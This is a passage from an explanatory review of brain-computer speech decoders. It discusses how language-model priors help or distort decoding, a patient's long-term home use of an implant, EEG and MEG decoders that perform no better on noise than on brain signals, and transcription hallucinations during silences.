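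By 2026, better neural networks were contributing more. When Feghhi and colleagues replaced the organisers' network with a newer one and kept their own search and language models, the word error rate fell from 9.37% to 8.08% on the first benchmark and from 5.77% to 4.44% on the public part of the second. With a slightly different network and a final language model to merge ten candidates, they reached 5.01% and 2.08%. The language model still mattered substantially. In a test on separate sentences from T12, the error rate rose from 14.2% to 17.2% when they applied it only at the end instead of throughout the search, and from 14.2% to 15.9% when they left out its fine-tuning on sentences from the two datasets.

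T12's sentences also came from Switchboard, a public collection of spoken English. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) warns that large language models may have been trained on it. If so, the benchmark overstates how much these models would help in a real conversation, which would not be in their training data.

Another approach puts the whole process into a single network. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, pretrained a network on 367 hours of neural recordings from people and monkeys, then connected it to a language model that generates the sentence directly. Using an ensemble of models, they cut the word error rate for such end-to-end systems from 24.69% to 10.22%, which is still about twice the lowest error rate for systems with separate stages. As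 with an AI assistant, researchers can't switch off the language model to see what the evidence alone would have produced.

### Repairs minus regressions

All the with-and-without figures are net figures, because they subtract the regressions from the repairs.

If the medians Moses and colleagues reported described a single set of 1,000 words, the evidence alone would get 395 right and adding the language model would bring this to 744, a net gain of 349. That gain could mean that the model repaired 349 words and broke none, or that it repaired all 605 wrong words and broke 256 of the 395 right ones. The second case is very unlikely, because the average number of errors fell for almost every sentence in the test, but a sentence with fewer errors can still have lost the word that mattered most to its meaning.

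The final error rate does limit how many regressions there can be, because every regression is still an error in the final output. At a word error rate of 2%, at most 2 words in 100 can be regressions. That is reassuring only if the errors are spread evenly. In the lake and wake example, the decoder was also wrong only 2% of the time, but every error was a request for the wake.

The *Jev* study doesn't report how many of the search's errors Jev corrected or how many of its correct answers Jev overturned, but its other figures allow an estimate. Jev kept the search's first choice for 72% of the 1,397 sentences. When it chose a different sentence, it was right 26.6% of the time, so it corrected about 104 errors. Overall, Jev picked the true sentence 67.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the search had, so it must also have overturned about 105 of the search's correct answers, or 11%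 of them.

| Search's first choice | Jev's own choice | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right (repair) | 7.4% |
| Right | Wrong (regression) | 7.5% |
| Right | Right | 60.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong (residual error) | 24.6% |

There were therefore more than 200 changes between right and wrong, but they nearly cancelled out. These are Jev's choices before the system combined them with the decoder's score. After combination, the word error rate on the 978 test sentences fell from 8.09% to 7.46%, so the decoder's score must have prevented some of the new errors or allowed more of the corrections. The search's first choice already included a 3-gram model, so the table shows only the effect of adding a second prior and omits any regressions that the 3-gram model caused.

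In speech recognition, a language model can replace a correct but uncommon word with a more common one. *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a language model that corrected transcripts of people with speech impairments. The recogniser had correctly written that a cub bear "teased" his papa, but the language model changed "teased" to "asked". Forms of "ask" appeared 424 times in the training data, and forms of "tease" only 7 times.

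### Speaking without text

Some implants turn brain activity into sound without first choosing words. According to *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), decoders that aim for low-level targets such as sounds are more vulnerable to noise and to changes in the signal over time, but those that aim for words or meanings may let prior expectations about language outweigh the evidence from the brain.

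*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (Wairagkar et al., 2025) describes a direct system built for T15, who also uses the text system. It produces sound almost as soon as he tries to speak, and it has no dictionary. He could say made-up words and interjections such as "hmm", turn a statement into a question by raising his pitch, and sing short melodies. He could also stress different words in "I never said she stole my money", which changes what the sentence implies. A text system would print the same seven words each time and leave the emphasis to the text-to-speech program.

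The drawback is that the speech is harder to understand. Listeners who chose from six possible sentences picked the right one about 94% of the time, but those who wrote down what they heard got only a little over half of the words right. The six options narrowed the possibilities for listeners, as a language model does for a decoder. *Data for: An instantaneous voice synthesis neuroprosthesis*, the accompanying data release, also includes a control experiment with a 50-word vocabulary that recorded the participant's remaining vocal sounds alongside his brain signals.

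*A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication* (Littlejohn et al., 2025) describes a system that produced speech in 80-millisecond steps as a woman who had lost her speech to a stroke silently attempted sentences. Its voice was modelled on recordings from before her injury, and it spoke about 47 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. The network predicts each new piece of sound partly from the pieces it has already produced, so it learns which sounds tend to follow which. This gives it its own prior, though a weaker one than that of a large language model trained on billions of words.

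He and colleagues list a more extreme case of a built-in prior, a 2020 system with a word error rate of only about 3% without an external language model. Its participants read the same 50 sentences used to train the network, so it could learn the sentences themselves and would have been unlikely to decode a new one correctly.

Direct systems make some errors easier to notice because they have no external language model to turn a non-word like "wabe" into a plausible word like "lake". But at a word error rate of 47%, the woman's nephew would have to ask her to repeat nearly every sentence, and many users would reasonably accept some overwriting to avoid that.

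The choice may become less stark as implants improve. When Chandra and colleagues tested their system on sentences from its training data, its word error rate was 6.8%, close to the 5.9% of the version that used a 5-gram model. This suggests the system can represent the link between brain activity and speech, but that under six hours of data from one person was too little for it to work well on new sentences. More electrodes should help too. Willett and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the number of electrodes cut the word error rate by about 43%. Their estimate included the language model, so it doesn't show how many electrodes the woman would need for her implant to reliably produce "wake" without the model.

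## What did two years of home use of a speech implant show?

A man with ALS used a speech implant at home for nearly two years to talk with his family and do his job. He judged 92% of its sentences at least mostly correct, but about a third still contained a mistake when he moved on. The benchmarks could not have shown this, because their participants copied sentences from a screen, while at home he chose his own words and nobody else knew for certain what they were.

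*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes this period. The man is T15, whose recordings make up the second benchmark. He has since allowed the researchers to name him as Casey Harrell, and he used the implant to write part of *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (Harrell and Card).

Surgeons placed four 64-electrode grids in Harrell's brain in 2023, when he was 45. For the first nine months, he could use the system only with a researcher present. From day 281 after surgery, his care partners could connect it themselves in about 20 minutes, and his average use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day. By day 678, he had used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words a minute. His alternatives were expert interpreters, at 6.8 words a minute,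 and a mouse he moved with his head, at 6.3. The implant was more than eight times as fast as either, so it could make many mistakes and still be well worth using.

### How Harrell rated his sentences

Words appear on a screen as Harrell tries to say them. When he finishes, he can correct the text, rate it, and choose whether a synthetic voice reads it aloud. The researchers asked him to rate strictly, so a sentence with "cat" in place of "cats" counted as wrong.

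| Harrell's rating | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| Correct at once | 53.3% |
| Correct after he changed it | 12.9% |
| Mostly correct, including one word wrong | 26.1% |
| Incorrect | 7.7% |

Harrell set the boundary between "mostly correct" and "incorrect" himself. In an interview printed in the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, he said a sentence was mostly correct if at least two thirds of its words were right. A ten-word sentence could have three wrong words and still qualify, although he thought most of the longer sentences he rated mostly correct were 85% to 95% right. Even one wrong word can change the meaning, as when "lake" replaces "wake".

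Card and colleagues published 12 of the decoded sentences with Harrell's permission, three for each rating, without the words he had intended. One reads "thank you and i will have this later". He marked it as having one word wrong, but a reader can't tell which. Another with a single error describes the computer "taking that attention and turning it into words". He was probably trying to say "intention". He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, which leaves unclear whether he meant to mention killer whales. The sentences he rated incorrect include stranger phrases, such as "premium waters for the anna doll". All three sentences with one wrong word would pass as ordinary English, though twelve selected examples can't show how often errors sound natural.

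Harrell fully corrected 23,566 sentences, changing 31,557 of their 248,586 words, or 12.7%. These sentences averaged 10.5 words and needed an average of 1.33 changes, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the researchers' replies. They exclude the worst failures, because Harrell said that when a sentence was "completely hot garbage", he labelled it incorrect without trying to fix it. The 12.7% therefore applies only to the sentences he fully corrected, not to everything he said or to all the sentences with mistakes.

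The ratings give a rough upper limit on word accuracy. If every sentence that he left as mostly correct or incorrect contained only one error, those roughly 61,900 errors plus the 31,557 words he changed would make up 4.8% of all the words. Many of the sentences had more than one error, so the decoder's accuracy at home, before corrections, was probably below about 95%.

### Why free speech scored lower

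When Harrell copied sentences from a screen, the system's best word accuracy was 99.2%, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Comparing that with the 53.3% of home sentences that were correct at once exaggerates the difference, because the first figure is for words and the second is for whole sentences. If errors were spread evenly, a decoder with 99.2% word accuracy would get about 92% of 11-word sentences completely right, and one with 95% accuracy would get only 57% right. But even 95% accuracy means about six times as many wrong words as in the best copying test, so a real difference still needs explaining.

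The way Harrell spoke accounts for some of it. He began by trying to speak aloud, then switched to mouthing words silently, which he found less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In the copying tests, accuracy was above 99% at 30.6 words a minute when he vocalised and 96.5% at 49.7 words a minute when he was silent. The researchers knew the intended words in these tests, so the drop is well established, but they can't separate the effect of silence from the effect of speed. The decoder may also have contributed, because the last three copying sessions used a newer, more accurate neural network.

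The researchers suspect that Harrell moves his mouth more strongly and precisely when he vocalises, which would produce clearer brain signals. Their recordings only partly support this. Vocalised speech changed activity more than silent speech in one of the four brain areas and less in another, with mixed results in the other two.

Card and colleagues had a rating and a length for every sentence, and they found that longer utterances were less likely to be completely correct. Harrell often ran several sentences together, and the longest utterance without an error had 215 words. Harrell, however, singled out sentences of "about three words or less" as a weakness, because the decoder works better with more context. Both observations can be true, since a longer sentence also gives the decoder more chances to make a mistake.

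As a cruder measure of fatigue, the researchers classed Harrell as tired or asleep if the eye tracker had not detected his gaze for at least two minutes. Only 3,714 of about 143,000 sentences (2.6%) met this test, and some of those were nonsense that the decoder produced while he slept. Extreme tiredness therefore can't explain most of the errors. Milder fatigue might explain more, but they did not assess it systematically.

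Topic is the hardest factor to isolate. Card and colleagues say it affected accuracy, but they had no independent record of Harrell's intended words, so they could not test whether unusual messages failed more often than ordinary ones. He could also turn on a privacy mode that stopped all recording, so the figures exclude anything he said in that mode.

His earlier, supervised conversations provide better evidence. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, researchers established what he had meant in 925 of 1,189 sentences by asking him, considering the context and examining the decoded phonemes. He and colleagues report word error rates from that study of 2.5% for copied sentences and 3.7% for conversation where his intended words were known. Speaking freely therefore seems to have added about one error per 100 words. The true increase was probably larger, since the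 264 sentences that the researchers could not confirm are likely to include some of the most garbled.

Software updates also changed the results. Fixing a bug in the system's background recalibration on day 412 immediately improved accuracy at home. Around day 600, the researchers installed the newer neural network but kept the same language models. Harrell said that more sentences were then completely correct and that more "hard to decode words" came through. Bayes' rule predicts this when the evidence gets stronger and the prior stays the same, though the researchers did not formally compare the two networks.

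### Correcting a sentence

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) describes how Harrell and the researchers developed the correction tools together. At first, he had to attempt the whole sentence again if any word was wrong, which proved impractical. From day 227, he could choose from the five sentences the decoder ranked as most likely. In the paper's illustration, the decoder has produced "Hello how did you?" and the user wants "Hello how are you?", but none of the five options contains "are".

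A tool added on day 462 solved that problem by letting Harrell select a wrong word and replace it with one from a list of words that fit the context. In the illustration, the list includes "are". From day 491 he could refresh the suggestions after making a change, and from day 505 he could insert or delete words. On day 565 the researchers added a full on-screen keyboard, which he could operate with his eyes or a brain-controlled cursor.

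From day 361, the researchers also tried to prevent errors by giving Harrell's recent sentences as context to the large language model that ranks candidate sentences. This should help when he stays on one subject, but it could hurt when he changes the subject or leaves an error uncorrected. The researchers don't report a separate test of the feature. Harrell can use a menu to clear the context, switch it off, or control a filter for swear words.

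Peracha and colleagues compared three versions of the correction screen.

| Correction screen | Attempts that ended in a fully correct sentence | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences only | 40% | 19 seconds |
| Sentences and words on separate screens | 41% | 34 seconds |
| Sentences and words together, with more editing tools | 59% | 62 seconds |

The researchers credit the design for the improvement. But the final redesign arrived on day 616, about two weeks after the new neural network, so some of the later sentences may have needed less repair. Harrell estimated a lower success rate, 30% to 40%, although he said he could almost always fix a word or two.

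At his average speed, Harrell could say about 58 words in the 62 seconds that a correction took, so he had reason to leave a minor error alone in conversation. Only 28% of the sentences that were not correct at first ended up fully correct. That figure includes sentences from before the tools existed and others that he chose not to fix.

### When the intended word is not on the list

Suppose the woman who wants to go to the wake has Harrell's system, and it writes "Take me to the lake". If her brain signal favoured "wake" strongly enough, the correct sentence may be among the five alternatives. Otherwise she can select "lake" and look for a replacement in a list of words that suit the context, but "shops" and "doctor" suit "Take me to the" at least as well as "wake". The replacement tool relies on a prior similar to the one that caused the mistake, so it will probably work least well for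 unusual words, where correction is most needed.

She can refresh the list, and since day 624 the system has offered a wider variety of words. If "wake" still doesn't appear, she can spell it on the keyboard or by attempting to say one letter at a time. When Harrell typed a replacement, he got a fully correct sentence 76% of the time, compared with 65% for the other editing options. He may have used typing for different kinds of errors, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the methods. Typing does let him enter a word that no list contains, such as an unusual name. But it requires good control of the eyes or cursor, and some people with advanced ALS lose control of their eye movements.

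She could also give up on "wake" and say "funeral". Harrell apparently resists such substitutions. He attributed most of his completely incorrect sentences to "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word", and told the researchers that their data would look very different without them. He cared most about the wording of those sentences, so a study of faithfulness should include them.

If Harrell settled for an easier word and the decoder got it right, he would still mark the sentence correct, because it matched what he had tried to say. A user could gradually learn to avoid words that the decoder gets wrong, and the accuracy figures would improve. There is no evidence that Harrell did this, but his ratings would not show it if he had.

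Harrell can correct a sentence before the synthetic voice reads it, which he could not do with a system that speaks as he goes. He still lists real-time conversion of brain signals to voice among the three improvements he most wants, along with a portable system and a wireless one. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that researchers at the same university, UC Davis, reached 94% word intelligibility with brain-to-voice conversion by reanalysing recordings, though experts said the method still needed testing in real time.

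### Errors the study could not count

Card and colleagues acknowledge that results from Harrell alone may not apply to people with other conditions or implants. They also had no way to check his ratings. When a reviewer asked whether they had tried to measure accuracy from the ratings, they replied that they did not know his intended sentences and could not reasonably ask him about every imperfect one. Harrell estimated that he pressed the wrong rating button less than 1% of the time, but that doesn't cover errors he failed to notice, such as a missing plural in a long sentence.

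The ratings also don't show what caused an error. A wrong word might come from a weak brain signal, from the language model replacing a correct reading, or from both. The paper doesn't report how many errors the language model introduced, and none of the three reviewers asked for that number.

When the researchers studied alertness, they did not know the intended words, so they compared the phonemes from the neural network with those in the language model's final sentence. They treated a larger difference as a sign of worse decoding. On the day they give as an example, the difference tended to be smaller when Harrell's brain signals were stronger, which was also when he seemed more alert. The difference measures how much the language model changed the network's output, but not whether the changes were right, because correcting an error can increase it as much as introducing one.

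Harrell's corrections could settle many of these cases. For each corrected sentence, the researchers could compare the network's phonemes, the language model's sentence and Harrell's final version. If the phonemes matched his version better than the language model's sentence did, the language model had probably made the output less accurate. Outside researchers can't do this analysis, because the team is keeping the home recordings and transcripts private to protect him.

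The network's training could also disadvantage unusual messages. Card and colleagues trained it on copied sentences and on home sentences that Harrell had confirmed as correct. Requiring confirmation helps avoid teaching the network to connect his brain activity with the wrong sounds, but it may favour what the decoder already gets right. If the system keeps failing on a word and Harrell doesn't correct it, those attempts never become training examples, so the word may improve more slowly than others. The study did not test this inference.

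Copied sentences should reduce the problem, because the researchers know the right words even when the decoder gets them wrong. Harrell's corrections should help too, if the network trains on the corrected text. He said he began checking every sentence with a single mistake after the researchers told him it was important. They also warned him that marking incorrect sentences as correct could make the decoder less accurate. If he overlooked a "lake" that should have been "wake", the network would train on his attempt at "wake" as an example of "lake".

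## What do decoders write when the signal is weak or absent?

A decoder with little or no usable signal usually still writes something, and most of that text comes from the prior. Some decoders produce real words in a meaningless order, others fluent sentences that the person never had in mind. Such output can score surprisingly well. Researchers have found published systems that did no better on brain recordings than on random numbers.

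Many of these cases involve sensors outside the head, which require no surgery but pick up a much weaker signal than Harrell's implant. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, which gives a clearer signal than EEG but needs a large machine.

### One decoder, two signals

In *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Brain2Qwerty system with both MEG and EEG. Their 35 healthy volunteers read a Spanish sentence, then typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. One neural network predicted each letter from half a second of brain activity around the keystroke, and a second adjusted the predictions using the rest of the sentence. A language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia then adjusted the output towards likely sequences of letters. The full system got 32% of characters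 wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. The journal version gives 29% and 65%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*.

A participant in the MEG machine typed "El beneficio supera los riesgos" ("The benefit outweighs the risks") as "Ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". All ten wrong letters are one key to the left of the correct ones, so the typist's right hand had probably slipped. Brain2Qwerty's output exactly matched the sentence the participant meant to type, rather than the keys they hit.

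Lévy and colleagues credit the language model with corrections like this. The neural networks may have made some of them, because the researchers treated the intended key as the right answer rather than the key pressed. Another attempt at the same sentence, with only two typing errors, shows what each stage contributed.

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| First network | EL GEFEDISIO SUIERA NOA RIESTII |
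| Second network, using the whole sentence | EL GENEFICON CUPERA LOS RIESGOO |
| Language model | EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS |

With EEG, the same design turned "La presencia de los tipos impone los retos" ("The presence of the types imposes the challenges") into "La declarada de los celos eran a los actos", roughly "The declared of the jealousy were to the acts". This was among the best EEG results. The output has exactly as many characters as the original because the system received one segment of the recording per keystroke. Every word is real Spanish, but a Spanish speaker would see at once that the sentence is wrong. The language model used only the previous eight characters, which was enough to form words and short phrases but not a sensible sentence.

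Expectations came from the two networks as well as the language model. Without the language model, the networks still decoded frequent words from MEG better than rare ones, and they got "k", "w" and "z" right no more often than chance. Those letters are rare in Spanish, so the networks had few examples to learn from and had probably also learned to predict them rarely.

### More correct words, fewer correct letters

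In June 2026, Meta released a second version that can write whole sentences. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine volunteers with MEG for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences, and *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* reports an average word error rate of 39%. *Text Without Typing*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, explains the design. An encoder turns the recording into letters, and a second network turns the encoder's output into a numerical estimate of each word. Qwen3-4B, a large language model the team fine-tuned for the task, uses both to write the sentence.

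The Decoder gives error rates for the encoder alone, for the encoder with an n-gram model like the one in the first version, and for the full system.

| System | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Full system with large language model | 39% | 31% |

The large language model got more words right than the n-gram model but more letters wrong than the encoder alone. This can happen because a word with a single wrong letter counts as one word error, and so does a completely different word, which can add several letter errors. Here is an invented example for "take me to the wake".

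| Output | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| tske mr to tge wakr | 4/5 = 80% | 4/19 = 21% |
| take us to the bank | 2/5 = 40% | 5/19 = 26% |

The second output has half as many wrong words as the first, but it would send the woman and her nephew to the bank. From the first, her nephew could probably work out what she meant.

Some real errors were more extreme. For the participant with the worst results, the system wrote "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the target was "cars are not allowed on this road". According to The Decoder, the team considers the word and meaning scores more important than the character score because communication depends on meaning. That is a fair reason to prefer the large language model on average, but its mistakes are harder to spot because they are fluent.

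The language model relied partly on evidence rather than guesswork. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026) describes a test from the Meta paper in which the large language model received only the encoder's letters, without the word estimates from the brain signal. It lowered the word error rate by about 6 points, compared with 16 for the full system, so most of its benefit depended on the additional evidence. The n-gram model lowered the rate by 12 points without those word estimates, probably because it could weigh several possible letters at each position, while the text-only language model read only the encoder's best guess.

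Madishetty's own system reads speech from the muscles of the face, and its word error rate stopped improving at 18.5% with a language model of 7 billion parameters. To check whether the model was reproducing memorized sentences, Madishetty counted the correct sentences it wrote that were not among the candidates from the muscle signal, and found none. This rules out memorization as a cause of a misleadingly low error rate, but the count excludes wrong sentences, so it can't show how often the model made something up.

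*Text Without Typing* reports that Meta's encoder got about half of all characters wrong after training on 20 hours of recordings and about a quarter wrong after 90 hours, and that the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

### Giving the decoder the right answer

Before Brain2Qwerty, several teams reported turning EEG into open-ended text. Their systems tried to reconstruct sentences people were reading, but a technique called teacher forcing made their scores misleading.

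A model that writes text predicts one word at a time from its input and the words so far. In training, developers usually supply the true preceding words instead of the model's own predictions, because this makes learning faster and more stable. Some EEG researchers did the same in testing. For "Take me to the wake", the model would receive "Take me to the" before predicting the last word, even if it had predicted the first four words wrongly. A real user's device can't do this because it doesn't have the true words.

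In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) retested a well-known system of this kind, with and without teacher forcing, on EEG recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They also trained and tested it on random numbers in place of EEG. The scores below are BLEU-1 scores, roughly the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence.

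| Words supplied during the test | EEG | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| True preceding words | 39.3% | 39.7% |
| The model's own preceding words | 13.7% | 14.2% |

Teacher forcing nearly tripled the score, but EEG did no better than random numbers with or without it. For one film review, the teacher-forced system produced the same garbled sentence from EEG and from random numbers. Without teacher forcing, the EEG version turned that review into "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The random-number version also began with "He was" and described a man's education. Much of the training text came from Wikipedia, which probably explains why the system wrote biographies.

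These systems had learned to ignore their input. Teacher forcing in training may encourage this, because the true preceding words predict the next word much better than a faint EEG signal does. The results show only that these models did not use the EEG signal on this dataset, so EEG may still contain information about language. According to *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025), Jo and colleagues later recommended testing without teacher forcing and showing that EEG significantly outperforms noise before claiming success.

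### Is EEG-to-text feasible after all?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* that it is. They tested eight models on the older reading data and also found no statistical difference between EEG and noise. They blame the data, because one person's EEG changes from day to day and the older recordings don't include the same sentence on different days. For their own dataset, COFETT, participants read sentences and then silently recalled them over eight days, repeating each sentence 4 or 16 times.

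The models in this study turned the EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, rather than into text. The researchers measured how well this embedding correlated with the embedding of the true sentence. Without teacher forcing, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 for EEG and from 0.01 to 0.07 for noise.

This is weak evidence that EEG can be turned into text. The training and test recordings came from different sessions, but participants repeated sentences across sessions, so a model could do well by recognising a sentence from training. When the researchers scored written text instead, the models became less sensitive to the difference between EEG and noise. For all eight models, the noise score listed for COFETT also matches the one for the older dataset to two decimal places, even though the two datasets contain different sentences. The researchers may have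 reused the old noise scores instead of rerunning the test.

Better evidence that EEG carries information about words comes from a narrower task. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, recorded one person reading about 240,000 words of Sherlock Holmes stories. Their decoder placed the correct word among its top ten more often than chance, for rare words as well as common ones. They separated this result from following the story's topic and from learning what tends to appear at each position in a recording, both of which can look like word recognition. However, the participant was looking at the words, so the study doesn't show that EEG reveals what someone wants to say.

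### What a match in meaning can hide

Researchers had previously used meaning-level scores with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain. Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, had people listen to stories in a scanner. A language model proposed continuations, and the system kept those that best matched the scans. D'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, explain that this method can't recover exact wording because each scan reflects all the words heard over several seconds.

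In a well-known example, a speaker says "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produces "She has not even started to learn to drive yet". The topic is right, but the decoder changed who was speaking and what she had done. A score for similar meaning goes up when the topic matches and may barely go down for these changes. It can show that the scans contain information about what someone heard, but not that the decoder preserved the message, because "I can feel my foot" and "I can't feel my foot" also share a topic.

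The Decoder reports that an earlier fMRI study had a word error rate of 92% to 94%, which matches this one. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) contrasts the new Brain2Qwerty's 61% word accuracy with 8% for "other non-invasive methods", which probably refers to the same work. If so, the comparison is uneven, because the fMRI system was meant to capture the gist of stories people heard, while Brain2Qwerty decodes sentences from the finger movements of people typing them.

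### Where a score comes from

A decoder can score well on noise even without teacher forcing if the way researchers cut up the recordings reveals something about the text. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found this problem in d'Ascoli and colleagues' method, which many later studies adopted.

The method takes three seconds of MEG from the start of each word a person hears, and a network decodes all the words in a sentence together. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring recordings overlap. By matching the shared parts, the network can infer when each word began and roughly how long it lasted, which helps it distinguish a short word like "the" from a long one. Jayalath and Parker Jones measured accuracy on the 50 most frequent words in a large dataset, giving each word equal weight.

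| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MEG, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, one word at a time | 9.5% |

Nearly all the benefit of decoding whole sentences came from timing. The same test suggests that timing explains little of the first Brain2Qwerty's performance, and the second version doesn't use keystroke times.

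Decoding one word at a time lowered this score but gave a language model more useful brain evidence. In a test on short care requests, Jayalath and Parker Jones combined five recordings of each word and used a language model to choose from 92 words.

| Sources combined | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain evidence alone | 74.3% |
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain evidence and language model | 36.6% |
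| Brain evidence from the wrong words and language model | 88.3% |
| Noise and language model | 97.1% |

The signal and the language model each got about a quarter of the words right alone, but together they got nearly two thirds. The language model did worse when combined with noise than on its own because the noise favoured random words. Its contribution to a good result therefore depended on a real signal, unlike in the EEG systems that Jo and colleagues tested.

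The best fusion weight was 0.5. Raising it to 2 increased the word error rate to 59.7%, and removing the language model increased it to 74.3%. The best weight also fell as the researchers combined more recordings of each word, as expected with stronger evidence. Telling the language model that the sentences were patients' requests cut the error rate from 55.2% to 36.6%. That instruction suits a test made of care requests, but it could hurt a patient who wanted to say something else.

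The test was easier than real communication in other ways. People heard the words instead of trying to say them, and the system was given each word's start time and the number of words in the sentence. The researchers also assembled the test sentences from recordings of separate words.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, found a similar shortcut. When recordings varied in length, a decoder given only noise chose the right answer 66.3% of the time, because length alone identified it. With recordings of equal length and no overlap between training and test material, accuracy on noise fell to near chance. With real MEG, the decoder then picked the correct speech clip from a large pool 44% of the time, and combining evidence from neighbouring parts of the sentence raised this to 52%. The gain disappeared when the researchers grouped the parts at random. These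 comparisons let them separate the effects of the shortcut, the brain signal at that moment, and context.

A decoder can score poorly even when the signal contains useful information. *MEG2text* (Yang and Duan, 2026) reports that some words received informative scores from the brain signal, but the decoder consistently chose other candidates. Changing how the decoder chose between words improved accuracy even though the brain features stayed the same. Some unusual words may therefore be recoverable without better sensors.

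### Text invented during silence

Speech recognisers usually get much stronger evidence than brain decoders, but that evidence stops when the speaker pauses. OpenAI's Whisper predicts each word from the audio and the words it has already written, so during a pause its output depends mostly on those earlier words and the patterns it learned in training.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) describe testing the speech recogniser Whisper in 2023 on interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages to be potentially harmful because they described violence, made false claims about people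 or implied a false source of authority. They found nothing comparable in the competing commercial recognisers they tried.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of the transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. It was more likely when a recording had more time without speech, and people with aphasia often pause to find a word. The difference between the groups is modest, but a person who struggles to speak may find it harder to notice and correct an invented sentence.

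Developers can reduce the problem by using a separate program to find the speech and sending only that to the recogniser. OpenAI later added a setting to Whisper's public code that skips long silences when the text around them looks invented. Either method will delete something the person did say if it mistakes quiet or slurred speech for silence. Neither helps when someone is clearly speaking but the words are hard to make out, as with the drug name that Gemini changed to "oxycontin".

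### Messages the user did not mean to send

This problem is harder for speech implants because the brain is always active. Harrell's decoder sometimes produced nonsense while he slept. Even when the user is awake and the signal is strong, the brain activity may not be an attempt to communicate.

Hearing other people speak can set off a decoder. Schippers and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, recorded activity from the surface of five people's brains while they spoke and while they listened. They trained programs to detect when each person was speaking. The programs that did this reliably also gave false alarms when the person was only listening, because the brain area that controls the mouth also responds to heard speech. If the woman's nephew talks about the lake, her implant could in principle start decoding even though she hasn't tried to speak. A language model might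 then turn that activity into a sentence, which her nephew would take for her reply.

Private thoughts are another source of unintended messages. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech and movement impairments who had electrodes in the brain. According to Marquardt and colleagues' summary, inner speech produced a weaker version of the activity for attempted speech. Kunz's team could decode imagined sentences in real time from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. They could also detect some number words when participants silently counted shapes on a screen, although nobody had asked them to say the numbers in their heads.

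Imagining speech takes less effort than attempting it, so some users may prefer a device that decodes inner speech. Kunz and colleagues tested a safeguard that made such a device ignore inner speech until the user imagined the passphrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised with more than 98% accuracy. A passphrase must rarely come to mind by accident, and this one is also easy to remember. For users who prefer to attempt speech, the team trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which greatly reduced the chance that it would output a private thought.

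The passphrase controls when the device decodes but not which thoughts it sends. Suppose the woman unlocks it to ask for a lift to the wake and then thinks, "I'd rather go to the lake." The decoder may get every word right and still reveal something she had decided to keep to herself.

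## Can a decoder tell when its output is wrong?

A decoder can often detect its own errors, though not reliably. Decoders tend to give wrong outputs lower confidence scores than right ones, but a prior can raise the score of an error without correcting it.

This matters when a system uses its confidence to decide which outputs need checking. Suppose the woman's implant speaks immediately when its confidence is high and shows her the sentence first when it is low. If it wrongly produces "Take me to the lake" with low confidence, she can fix the mistake in private, but if its confidence is high, her nephew hears the request before she can object. In the home study by Card and colleagues, Harrell could check every sentence on a screen before the voice read it, which is safer but slower.

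### Calibration and abstention

A decoder is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 80% of the outputs to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure calibration error, researchers group outputs by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the differences.

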